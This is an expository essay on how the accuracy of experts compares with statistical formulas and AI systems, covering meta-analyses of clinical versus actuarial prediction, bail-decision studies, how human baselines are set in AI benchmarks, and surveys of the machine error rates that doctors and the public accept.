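Grove and Meehl describe a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that covers 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. The subjects included medical diagnosis, parole violations, success in job training and business failure. For each study the team took the median difference between experts and formulas. They counted it as a clear win only if it was at least as large as the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. On that measure:

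- 64 studies favoured the formula.
- 64 showed about equal accuracy.
- 8 favoured the expert.

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Grove and Meehl say that in the earlier literature it seemed fair to count ties in the formula's favour, since a formula usually costs less. Lower cost is a good reason to use a formula, but a tie is no evidence that experts are less accurate. In more than half of the 136 studies, experts were about as accurate as the formula or better. The eight studies in which experts did better had no obvious feature in common, although the team had hoped to find areas where experts did well. Grove and Meehl attribute those eight results to chance and the experts'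 additional information.

They also found that experience made little or no difference to how experts did relative to formulas, and that years of training made none. If the best expert is to be the comparator, a senior clinician may not set a higher standard than a junior one at this kind of prediction. Professors easily outscored residents in the test on treating abnormal blood fats, but that test measured knowledge of a guideline. A clinician who predicts violence or recovery often never learns whether she was right, so she may gain little from practice.

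Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis in 2006, covering 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* gives its main results as a 13% advantage in accuracy for statistical methods overall and 17% for predicting violent or criminal behaviour. Recht reports that, of 48 predictions, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% showed comparable performance and 10% favoured the clinician. The two teams searched many of the same decades of research, so their meta-analyses probably share some studies.

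The third is about hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies and measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
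| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples before any correction for weights that fit one sample too closely. In the exception, a group of 38 students, the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula. The faculty had some information that the formula didn't use. With the strictest correction, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but experts did not outperform it on any outcome.

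Kuncel and colleagues describe the formula as more than 50% better than the experts at predicting job performance, which is correct as a ratio of correlations. But the squared correlation, which measures the share of variation explained, is about 19% for the formula and about 8% for the experts. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise in the supervisors' ratings used to measure job performance.

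Much of this literature is old, and some of it is poor. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) examined nine reviews that compared unaided judgments of criminal risk with structured ones. Of the 46 underlying studies of unaided judgment, two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological flaws. Many of the studies used a decision, such as whether to release someone, as a stand-in for a prediction. A board may release a prisoner it considers dangerous for legal reasons, and such a study would wrongly count the release as a failure to foresee danger.

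Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) then did the review they thought was missing. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* covers 31 studies that compared the two directly, with 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools were still significantly more accurate for violent, sexual and general offending, even after the team accounted for the studies' risk of bias. So the flaws in the older studies don't seem to explain the result, at least for crime.

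In medical diagnosis, by contrast, prediction rules have rarely beaten doctors in the few direct comparisons. Often the main difference is in how readily a patient is classified as ill. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook since updated, mentions an emergency doctor's complaint that some of these rules are useless or even harmful. It adds that a rule a good clinician doesn't need might still bring a bad one up to standard. If so, a rule could fail to beat the best available doctor and still improve on current care.

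### Why experts lose accuracy

An expert might combine the facts badly by giving them the wrong weights or by changing the weights from one case to the next. The wrong weights matter surprisingly little. In a 1979 article, Dawes discussed improper linear models, which are formulas whose weights nobody has fitted to the data. He found that formulas with equal weights still predicted outcomes better than expert judges did. So did formulas with random weights, as long as each weight had the right sign.

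Simply adding test scores can predict job performance almost as well as weighting them ideally. Suppose two test scores, measured on the same scale, both predict performance and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and the ideal formula gives the first score twice the weight of the second. The simple sum then has a correlation of 0.98 with the ideal formula. If the ideal formula predicts performance with a correlation of 0.60, the sum predicts it with a correlation of 0.59. If people who do well on one test instead tend to do poorly on the other, with a correlation of −0.5, the sum's correlation with the ideal formula falls to 0.87.

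The samples in Kuncel and colleagues fit this account. In eight of them the formula used equal weights, and it beat the expert every time. These results are particularly convincing because fitting weights to the data can make a formula look more accurate than it is, and these weights were not fitted. Grove and Meehl found, however, that formulas with fitted weights generally did better than those with equal weights.

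Inconsistency costs experts more. Kuncel and colleagues explain it with the lens model, a way of analysing judgments that compares two formulas. One predicts the outcome from the facts as well as possible. The other predicts the expert's own judgments from the same facts, and so captures the weights she uses on average. If she has no insight beyond the facts in the formulas, then:

expert's accuracy = accuracy of the best formula × agreement between the two formulas × expert's consistency

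Consistency here means how closely an expert's judgments follow her own average weights. An expert who on average weights the two test scores equally, and whose consistency is 0.70, would have an accuracy of 0.60 × 0.98 × 0.70, or about 0.41. A formula that applied her average weights to everyone would have an accuracy of 0.59. Kuncel and colleagues report that models of experts consistently outperform the experts themselves, and call this "one of the most striking findings" of this research.

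An expert's departures from her usual weights may improve her judgment if she makes them for the right reasons. In Meehl's classic example, a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such facts when a formula couldn't account for them, but he wanted to know how often they were right when they thought they had noticed one.

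On an ordinary Friday, the odds are nine to one that the professor goes to the movies. A clue makes staying at home the better prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays at home as on Fridays when he goes. A broken leg easily meets that test, but looking tired probably doesn't. Experts seem to treat too many weak clues as if they were broken legs. Kuncel and colleagues report that experts typically add little or no insight beyond a formula. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* notes that experts who can see the formula's answer still do worse than the formula, apparently because they give their own opinion too much weight. Judges who can override an algorithm's advice are tempted to do the same.

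### Recht's explanation

The psychological account treats the experts' defeat as a discovery about people. Recht thinks it follows almost by definition from the way Meehl set up the contest. His argument has four steps:

1. Score every prediction against what happened, and rank the predictors by their average score.
2. Sort people into groups whose recorded data are identical. A predictor who has only those data must treat everyone in a group alike.
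3. Within a group, the average score depends only on the prediction and on the share of the group who have the outcome. If that share is *q*, the prediction is *p* and *S* is the score, the average is *q* × *S*(*p*, yes) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, no).
4. The best prediction for each group is therefore a function of *q*, which is a rate. The way to estimate a rate is to count past cases.

Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. Predicting that none will is right 70 times. An expert who picks out 20 as dangerous, using only the shared record, can expect to be right about six of those and 56 of the other 80, or 62 in total. Varying the predictions also does worse when they are probabilities and the penalty is the square of the error. Saying 30% for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.21, while saying 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half gives an expected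 0.25.

Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure settles which method is best. The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to an expert who has the same data as the formula, and in most of Grove and Meehl's studies the expert had more. An expert who had interviewed the parolees and could pick out 20 of whom 12 would reoffend would be right 74 times and beat the rule. The four steps don't exclude this possibility, so it took studies to show that experts with more information rarely beat the rule.

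The proof also concerns the best possible rule, which knows the true rates. A real rule has to estimate them from past cases, and can do badly if it uses too few facts or too many, or if data are missing. The rates also change. Recht reports that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, although they become ineffective within a few years. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason. A health service that compares its doctors with a score from the 1990s is using a weaker rule than the one in Recht's proof.

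More importantly, the proof takes as given which outcome to predict and how to score the predictions. A doctor or judge may care about benefits that nobody records, and a person affected by a decision cares more about her own case than about the average. Recht also warns that professionals who spend their time following rules may lose their expertise. The more accurate predictor in Meehl's comparison may therefore not be the better decision-maker, though none of this makes experts better at prediction.

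A prediction may not answer the decision-maker's question. The legal scholar Sonja Starr, writing on sentencing, distinguished a person's risk of reoffending under current conditions from how the sentence would change that risk. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* calls this distinction the strongest part of her critique. A high-risk defendant may be no less likely to reoffend after a long sentence than after a short one. In that case, even an accurate risk score gives a judge no reason to choose the long sentence.

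### Outcomes that nobody observes

An expert's errors are harder to count when her decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. A company doesn't learn how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job, and a doctor who orders no test may not find out that the patient was ill. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome a program learns from.

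The danger is that experts may act on information that isn't in the records. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge sees that half of them are behaving erratically and jails those 50. Of the 50 she releases, ten fail to return to court. A program trained on the released defendants will estimate a 20% risk for everyone with this record. If half of the jailed defendants would have failed to return, releasing all 100 would lead to 35 failures instead of the 20 that the program predicts. The program would look better than the judge only because she jailed the defendants whose failures would have shown that its estimate was too low.

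Selective labels also complicate the older studies. If an admissions committee's ratings decide who gets in, researchers can later examine grades only for students with high ratings. Those ratings differ so little that they will hardly correlate with grades, even if the committee was good at rejecting weak applicants. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for this selection, but they expected a correction would only widen the formula's advantage. That need not be true where the expert's own judgment determined who was selected, because selection would then have reduced the expert's correlation most.

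### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way to deal with much of this problem. They studied bail hearings in New York City, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or to jail to await trial. They use "crime" as shorthand for failing to appear in court, which is the risk that state law told judges to consider. Judges differ in leniency, and cases reach them more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The comparison then works like this:

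1. Train a program on past cases to predict from a defendant's record how likely he is to fail to appear.
2. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. What those people did next is on record.
3. Have the program "jail" the riskiest of them, by its own ranking, until the release rate falls to that of a stricter group of judges.
4. Compare the failures among the people who remain with the failures among those whom the stricter judges released.

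Suppose each group of judges sees 1,000 defendants. The lenient judges release 900, of whom 180 fail to appear. The strict judges release 800, of whom 150 fail to appear, so they prevent 30 failures by jailing 100 more people. The program starts from the lenient judges' 900 and jails the 100 it ranks as riskiest. Because the lenient judges released those 100, we know how many failed to appear. If 60 did, jailing them would have cut failures from 180 to 120. The program would then have prevented twice as many failures as the strict judges with the same number of additional people in jail.

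*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls this method contraction and also applies it to data from health care and insurance. The program starts with the lenient judges' decisions about whom to jail, which reflect anything they noticed in court, so the method tests only the program's choice of additional people to jail. It also can't evaluate a policy of releasing more people than the most lenient judges do.

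*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) addresses cases where experts all make the same choice. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes to learn from. The paper proposes using the experts' shared decision in place of the missing outcome when there is reason to think their agreement comes from expertise. That seems sensible for training a program, but using it to compare the program with experts would be circular, because the program could do no better than agree with them.

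Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known figures come from a broader simulation in which the program ranks all the defendants afresh. Crime would fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jailing rate could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Unlike contraction, this simulation fills in outcomes for jailed defendants by assuming they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The figures are best read as estimates of what was possible if judges had followed the program exactly.

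The 2017 working paper version of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* reported similar results from a national dataset. It also described a program trained to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that a key problem was that judges respond to noise as if it were a signal. Judges make such decisions every working day, yet they show the same weakness that lens model analyses have found in recruiters and psychologists.

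The main objection is that judges may not be trying to minimise failures to appear. A judge might release a risky defendant because he would lose his job if jailed, or because he looks after young children. She might worry more about violence than about missed court dates, or want to avoid jailing one racial group more than another. It would then be a mistake to count her decision as a failed prediction.

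Kleinberg and colleagues checked the other aims of judges that they could measure. In their simulations, using the program's ranking reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time. A judge who also cared about any of these things would therefore still have done better with the ranking. The checks can't cover aims that the data don't record, such as concern for a defendant's children. But if such aims explained the whole gap between judges and the program, judges would be deliberately accepting a great deal of avoidable risk, which is harder to believe given the evidence that they react to noise.

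### How low the human baseline can be

Courts have sometimes accepted experts whose measured accuracy was very poor. In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan reviewed the five available studies of clinicians' predictions of violence and estimated that the predictions were right at most one time in three. The American Psychiatric Association told the US Supreme Court that psychiatrists should not testify about long-term dangerousness, but the Court rejected the argument in 1983 (Viljoen et al., 2021). A later reanalysis found that clinicians did modestly better than chance. Even so, requiring a machine to match the experts whom courts already trusted would have set a very low standard.

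Risk assessment tools beat that standard but aren't good in absolute terms. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 studies of 11 tools and judged the tools' performance poor to moderate. They measured performance as the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen reoffender than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't reoffend. That chance would be 0.5 for a coin toss, and it ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 for the tools in independent studies. Small studies and studies co-written by a tool's developers tended to overestimate performance.

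Palo Alto University cites a 2012 meta-analysis of tools for predicting violence. Of the people the tools classed as high-risk, 41% went on to commit a violent offence. Detaining 100 such people would prevent 41 from offending and needlessly detain 59. On expected loss, that is worth doing only if failing to detain someone who would offend is more than about 1.4 times as bad as detaining someone who wouldn't. How bad each error is doesn't depend on how well psychiatrists would have predicted violence.

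AI can also be compared with experts who use a structured method. Many forensic psychologists now use structured professional judgment, in which the evaluator rates a fixed list of risk factors and then reaches their own conclusion. Palo Alto University reports that this predicts violence about as well as formulas do. A program that beats unaided clinicians may therefore only match a clinician with a good checklist. Adding up a few facts, a method that has beaten experts since Burgess's tally, takes even less work, and accuracy is no reason to replace it with a program that can't beat it.

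The studies since 1954 give good reason to measure experts' accuracy instead of assuming it, and to expect modest scores when the task is predicting what people will do. They don't show that any particular AI system will perform well, because each study tested a specific rule on a specific group of people. A hospital or court that wants to rely on a new program needs to test it on its own cases, and keep testing it as the mix of people in those cases changes.

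## Tests of AI against experts and the choice of whose score counts

Developers often compare new AI systems with people on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The published result usually includes a single human score, calculated from the work of several people who disagree. Calculating that score differently can change whether the AI or the humans score higher.

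In *OmniVCBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about cells, three cell biologists with PhD-level training answered the same 300 multiple-choice questions. They scored 55.3%, 71.3% and 74.7%, for a mean of 67.1%. A model that scored 70% would therefore be above the experts' mean but below two of the three experts. The lowest score would have been 58.7% if the researchers had excluded the 17 questions to which that biologist gave no valid answer, instead of counting them as wrong.

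### One physician or several

*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with six leading AI models from late 2025 on the MedEvalArena test. The models wrote difficult questions in the style of American specialist exams, vetted each other's questions, and answered the 300 that passed. Five board-certified physicians answered 90 of them. For 30 questions, a single physician's answer counted. For the other 60, two physicians answered, and if they disagreed, a third who hadn't seen their answers settled the disagreement.

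| Who answered | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 30 | 73.3% |
| Two physicians, with a third if they disagreed | 60 | 91.7% |
| Physicians overall | 90 | 85.6% |
| Six models together | 90 | 94.4% |

The overall figure of 85.6% combines results from doctors working alone and from groups of doctors, so a different mix of the two would have given a different baseline.

The first two rows cover different questions, so the 18-point gap between them could be partly due to easier questions in the second. The published figures allow a rough check. The two physicians disagreed on 19 of the 60 questions, so one was right and the other wrong on each of those. After the third opinions, 55 answers were right. Both physicians must therefore have been right on at least 36 questions, and at most on the 41 where they agreed. This means that a physician working alone averaged between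 76% and 84% on these 60 questions. Consulting a colleague or two raised accuracy on the same questions by roughly 8 to 16 points.

The models' 94.4% is also a group score. A question counted as correct if at least three of the six models got it right, so even a three–three split counted. Individually, the models scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on the full set of 300 questions. For a clinic that wants to replace one doctor working alone, a single model looks better, but no single model exceeded the score of about 92% for doctors who consult each other on hard cases. These comparisons are loose because the question sets differ, but they show how much the result depends on whether the clinic's doctors already consult each other.

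On the 90 shared questions, the models together got 85 right and the physicians 77. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .08), meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time if the two groups were equally accurate. Given those totals, the P value is possible only if the models alone were right on 12 questions, the physicians alone on four, and neither on one. Prem and colleagues present the physicians' score as a guide to how hard the questions were. They had planned a test that could detect a gap of 14 or 15 points, and they estimate that detecting a three-point difference would take more than 2,600 questions and 4,500 physician responses. A regulator who set a non-inferiority margin of three points would need a test of roughly that size.

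### The best attempt and the paid job

*TasteVal*, which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, uses a harder human baseline, the best expert attempt at each task. Twenty-four experts were recruited for eight tasks, about three per task. Each expert proposed experiments to an AI coding agent, which ran them on one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. The models worked under the same rules.

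The main result is a "compute multiplier". If a model needs 20 hours of processor time to reach the score that the best expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Most of this advantage was speed, as its final results were only 14% better than the best expert's, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.72 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 1.60, but both intervals extend below 1, so neither model was clearly better than the best experts.

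A baseline set by the best human score rises with the number of people recruited. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85 and the best of ten 1.54. The best score is also partly due to luck. *TasteVal* averages six runs of each model but takes the best human run, which favours the humans. Opus 5.5's lead over the average expert is therefore probably larger than 2.30 suggests.

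Even two people working together might score below a baseline that counts a question as correct if either of them got it right. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, at least one of two lay participants was right on 91% of the questions that both answered. A pair could reach 91% only if they chose the right answer every time just one of them had it.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used finished commercial work as the baseline instead. Freelancers in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis supplied the brief for a past project, the input files and the work they had produced. The 240 projects had a median cost of $200 and took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare an AI system's version with the freelancer's and decide whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept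 it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

In October 2025 the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. So Opus 5.5 outperforms the best of several experts on one test but falls short of a single freelancer on about four-fifths of the projects in the other.

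The tasks probably explain much of this. *TasteVal*'s tasks come with a quick automatic score that tells the model whether it is improving, and most freelance work doesn't. When the researchers withheld that score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. (With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant.)

The baselines differ too. On the Remote Labor Index, the original freelancer has a pass rate of 100% by definition, because the researchers kept only projects that a professional had completed successfully. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how often a second freelancer doing the same job would match the first. If the two were equally good, the second would pass half the time if there were no ties, and between 50% and 100% of the time if there were, because ties count as passes. A pass rate of 41.3% may therefore be closer to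 ordinary professional work than it looks.

A client deciding whether to hire a person or use a machine should care most about that missing figure, because it describes the person they would get. The best human attempt at each task is a better baseline for an AI company that wants to know whether a model outperforms its strongest researchers.

### Experts who write the answer key

In the invented clinic, the machine's correct findings counted as false alarms when the reference standard had overlooked them. For the same reason, nobody can show that a machine is better than the panel of experts who wrote the answer key. The panel's mistakes also limit the score that anyone else can reach. For yes-or-no cases, if the machine's errors are independent of the errors in the answer key:

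measured accuracy = (machine's accuracy × key's accuracy) + (machine's error rate × key's error rate)

If one expert writes the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, a perfect machine would score only 90%. A second expert who is equally accurate, and whose errors are independent of the first's, would score 82%, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The machine's real ten-point advantage over the second expert would therefore look like eight. If the key were instead the majority verdict of three such experts with independent errors, it would be right 97.2% of the time, and a perfect machine would score 97.2%.

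Letting those three experts take the test as well would be unfair, because their own votes helped to decide the majority answer. Each of them would agree with the majority about 91% of the time, while an equally good outsider would agree about 88% of the time. A program can also benefit from a lack of independence. If it was trained on the diagnoses of similar experts, it may learn their mistakes, which would then count as correct under the key.

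Experts often disagree by much more than this example assumes. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research on examiners, including a study in which 28 people graded computing coursework with a shared rubric. Agreement between graders was close to zero, and individual graders were inconsistent when they graded the same work twice. In the clinical exams for membership of Britain's Royal Colleges of Physicians, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25.

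Some answer keys contain errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert-level questions, and found that the official answer to 16 of them was incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would score at most 84% against that key, and a model could score higher only by reproducing some of its errors.

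MedEvalArena has the opposite problem because models wrote its answer key. A question entered the test only if at least four of the six models judged it logically valid and at least four found it medically acceptable. The physicians flagged 17 of the 90 questions as possibly inaccurate or illogical, but another physician, with an AI tool for searching the medical literature, upheld the key for all 17. This is reassuring about the questions that passed, but four of the six models were 17 to 33 percentage points more likely to give a question the top rating for accuracy if they had answered it correctly. Vetting by models may therefore discard some good questions that models get wrong, and physicians did not systematically check the rejected ones.

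Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, recommend using several experts with a suitable method for combining their opinions, recording how uncertain the diagnosis is, and using post-mortem diagnoses where they exist. A reference standard that doesn't depend on expert opinion is better still. *TasteVal* scores each solution on data that the researcher, human or machine, never sees, so a model can score higher than every expert who tried. Medical trials can use patients' later outcomes in the same way.

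### Experts without their usual tools, time or colleagues

A doctor with a difficult case can look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. A test that rules these out sets a weaker human baseline than ordinary practice would. In a hospital, for example, a hard question about arthritis would go to a rheumatologist. MedEvalArena's questions covered 31 specialties, but its six physicians, including the one who reviewed flagged questions, were three internists, two general surgeons and a neurologist.

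*TasteVal* gave its experts more support. It chose people with research experience in the subject of their task and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about it beforehand. A human run cost $9,123 on average, and an Opus 5.5 run cost $282. Even so, the experts had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. An automatic monitor rejected proposals that were too vague for the coding agent to carry out, about 5.6 per run from the best experts and 0.5 from Opus 5.5. The rejection rate for all the experts was 69% lower in the last ten hours of processor time than in the first ten, which suggests that they needed practice. Rejected proposals used up none of the 40 hours, so they probably did little harm to the experts' scores.

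The experts also couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. That rule suits a test of whether a model's judgment is better than a person's, but a laboratory whose researchers already use AI every day needs a comparison with researchers who have those tools.

A weak human baseline can help or hurt a developer, depending on what the test measures. Testing a diagnostic program against tired or hurried doctors makes it look fit for use, which helps the company sell it. But in tests of dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that a human score that is too low can make the model seem more dangerous than it is.

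### Errors that an average hides

Two systems with the same average score can fail in very different ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 86%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

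Some drop was inevitable, because a system that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will be right four times in a row only 88.5% of the time. One that always fails the same 3% of questions and never fails the others will be right four times in a row on 97% of questions. The second system is much easier to use safely, because people can learn which questions to keep for themselves. The leading models seem closer to the first system. Given four chances, all five could solve every group of questions, so their failures were lapses rather than missing abilities.

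These figures don't measure how often such lapses happen in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure would seem absurd to an ordinary person. A random sample of easy questions would produce fewer errors.

People also make mistakes that look absurd to an observer. Some questions in *FlowBench* require participants to imagine how a scene changes after a movement. When the movement changed which objects were nearer, lay participants were right 54% of the time, close to chance, and every wrong answer would have been right before the movement. People also did much worse than GPT-6 Astra on questions that involve judging distances, answering 71.3% correctly against the model's 85.6%, although the two answered different sets of questions.

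An unexpected error can do more harm than an expected one, as when robotaxis brake for no visible reason. Suppose two readers of X-rays each miss 3% of fractures. One misses only hairline cracks, which the treating doctor knows are difficult to spot and may check for with a second scan. The other sometimes misses an obvious break, which nobody expects, so nobody orders a second scan. The second reader can be expected to do more harm, despite the equal error rates. A hospital should therefore compare which kinds of cases people and machines get wrong, and run the machine several times on the same case and on slightly altered versions of it.

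### What to report about a human score

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what AI developers should publish when they use a human baseline. Its minimum requirements go beyond the number of participants and their qualifications:

- The report should give the human scores in a form comparable with the model's. For full credit, it should also give the uncertainty in those scores and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test.
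- It should state how long people had and what resources they could use. Full credit also requires it to explain how the developer motivated them and how long they typically spent on a question.
- For full credit, it should explain how the developer recruited them.

A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as a threshold agreed by a panel of experts. If the model isn't among the most advanced, the developer can instead compare it with a leading model that scores higher. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of a ratchet effect, in which a model with a worrying level of ability can look weak because the leading models have become more capable.

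Several of these rules draw on a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, which calls for more rigorous and transparent human baselines. It recommends calculating in advance how many participants a test needs. SimpleBench, a set of just over 200 trick and common-sense questions, shows why. Its human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people without specialist knowledge. The site used to state that people did better than every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed that out. Nine people were too few to support a claim based on a 1.8-point gap.

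Developers were not reporting all this in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from that spring with the standard and found noticeable differences. Full compliance would not settle which comparator is right either, because the rules cover what a developer discloses and let the developer choose the people used for comparison. It would help if developers also published every participant's score, as *OmniVCBench* does, so that readers could work out the average, the best and the spread.

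### The case for testing people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to testing AI alone against people alone. They argue that benchmarks steer what developers build, so these tests encourage systems that replace people. The tests also give no credit for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping a colleague learn. The paper cites research in which improving an AI system's own accuracy made the human-machine pair perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong.

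Recruiting people to test every new version of a model would be slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose three stages: cheap tests of the machine alone, then tests with simulated human partners, and finally tests with real people for systems close to release. They concede that simulated partners probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. They still support testing the machine alone. In their view, a driverless car needs thorough testing by itself, but it also works among other drivers and the operators who monitor the fleet.

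In MedEvalArena, the physicians and the models were both wrong on only one of the 90 questions, so a physician and model pair that always knew which answer to trust would have got 89 right. Experiments on real pairs are needed to show how close people come to that.

Testing doctors and machines as pairs changes the comparison but still requires a baseline. If doctors get 80% of cases right alone and 85% with a machine's advice, and the machine gets 90% right alone, the pair does better than current practice but worse than the machine. Comparing the pair only with unaided doctors would not show that the machine does better alone, so the test should measure the machine's accuracy too.

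## Surveys and experiments on how much machine error people accept

Accuracy tests can show whether a machine makes fewer errors than a doctor or a driver, but not how many errors the people affected will tolerate. Some researchers have asked people to name an acceptable error rate, and they usually name a lower one for machines than for humans. Others have run experiments in which people choose between a machine and a human, sometimes with money at stake. The experiments' results are more mixed, and they help in judging how seriously to take the survey answers.

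### Doctors and patients

After the Copenhagen hospital's knee program got its first patient wrong, Lenskjold and colleagues polled the radiology department at a morning meeting in February 2022. They asked how often radiologists and radiographers may make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and how often AI may. On average, the 44 staff in the analysis would accept error rates of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI. The figure for people is about the actual error rate of human readers of knee X-rays, so the staff were in effect accepting their colleagues' current performance. The program's 13% error rate was nearly twice what they would accept from AI.

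The poll was too small and informal for its exact figures to mean much. Secretaries and administrators took part as well as people who read X-rays, and everyone answered the question about humans first. The team also excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, and narrow the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. Answers about AI also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which is more than their average.

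*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* is based on better samples. In 2025 the researchers posted a questionnaire to 500 randomly chosen Swedish physicians and 500 randomly chosen adults, of whom 45% and 31% replied, or roughly 225 and 155 people. The questionnaire described three tasks and how well humans now do them: triage of patients with chest pain, triage of patients with sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on electrocardiograms. Respondents then gave the largest number of cases they would let an AI miss or refer needlessly. Both groups wanted the AI to beat the humans on all three tasks. These are the figures for chest pain, with an invented program added for comparison:

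| | Emergencies caught, out of 100 | Needless referrals, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 84 | 66 |
| Physicians' minimum for AI | 95 | 50 |
| Public's minimum for AI | 100 | 50 |
| Invented program | 90 | 60 |

The hypothetical program makes fewer errors of both kinds than the nurse, so its expected loss is lower whatever weight we give to a miss. It would still fail both groups' standards, so a hospital that applied either one would keep the nurse and miss six more emergencies in every hundred.

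The standards are also harder to meet than they look, because respondents set separate limits for misses and false alarms, and a program can usually reduce one only by increasing the other. On the usual assumption of bell-shaped curves, the nurse's results correspond to a score of about 0.66 and the physicians' minimum to about 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. A program that was no better than the nurse at telling emergencies from other cases could catch 95 of 100 emergencies only by needlessly referring about 86 of the other 100 patients. To be sure of catching all 100, it might have to refer almost everyone. Rasmus Arvidsson, one of the researchers, says in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that a program which called every patient ill would catch every serious disease but would be useless.

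Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, asked Australian dermatologists to choose a human comparator instead of a number. For a program that helps dermatologists with diagnosis, 30.3% of the 122 respondents wanted an error rate equal to that of the best dermatologist, and another 22.1% wanted a lower one. About 37% would accept a program that matched or beat the average dermatologist, and 4.1% would accept one that matched the worst. The question didn't specify whether "the best dermatologist" meant the best in a clinic or the best in the country, which is a much higher standard. Only 16.2% of those invited replied, so the results may overrepresent dermatologists with strong views about AI.

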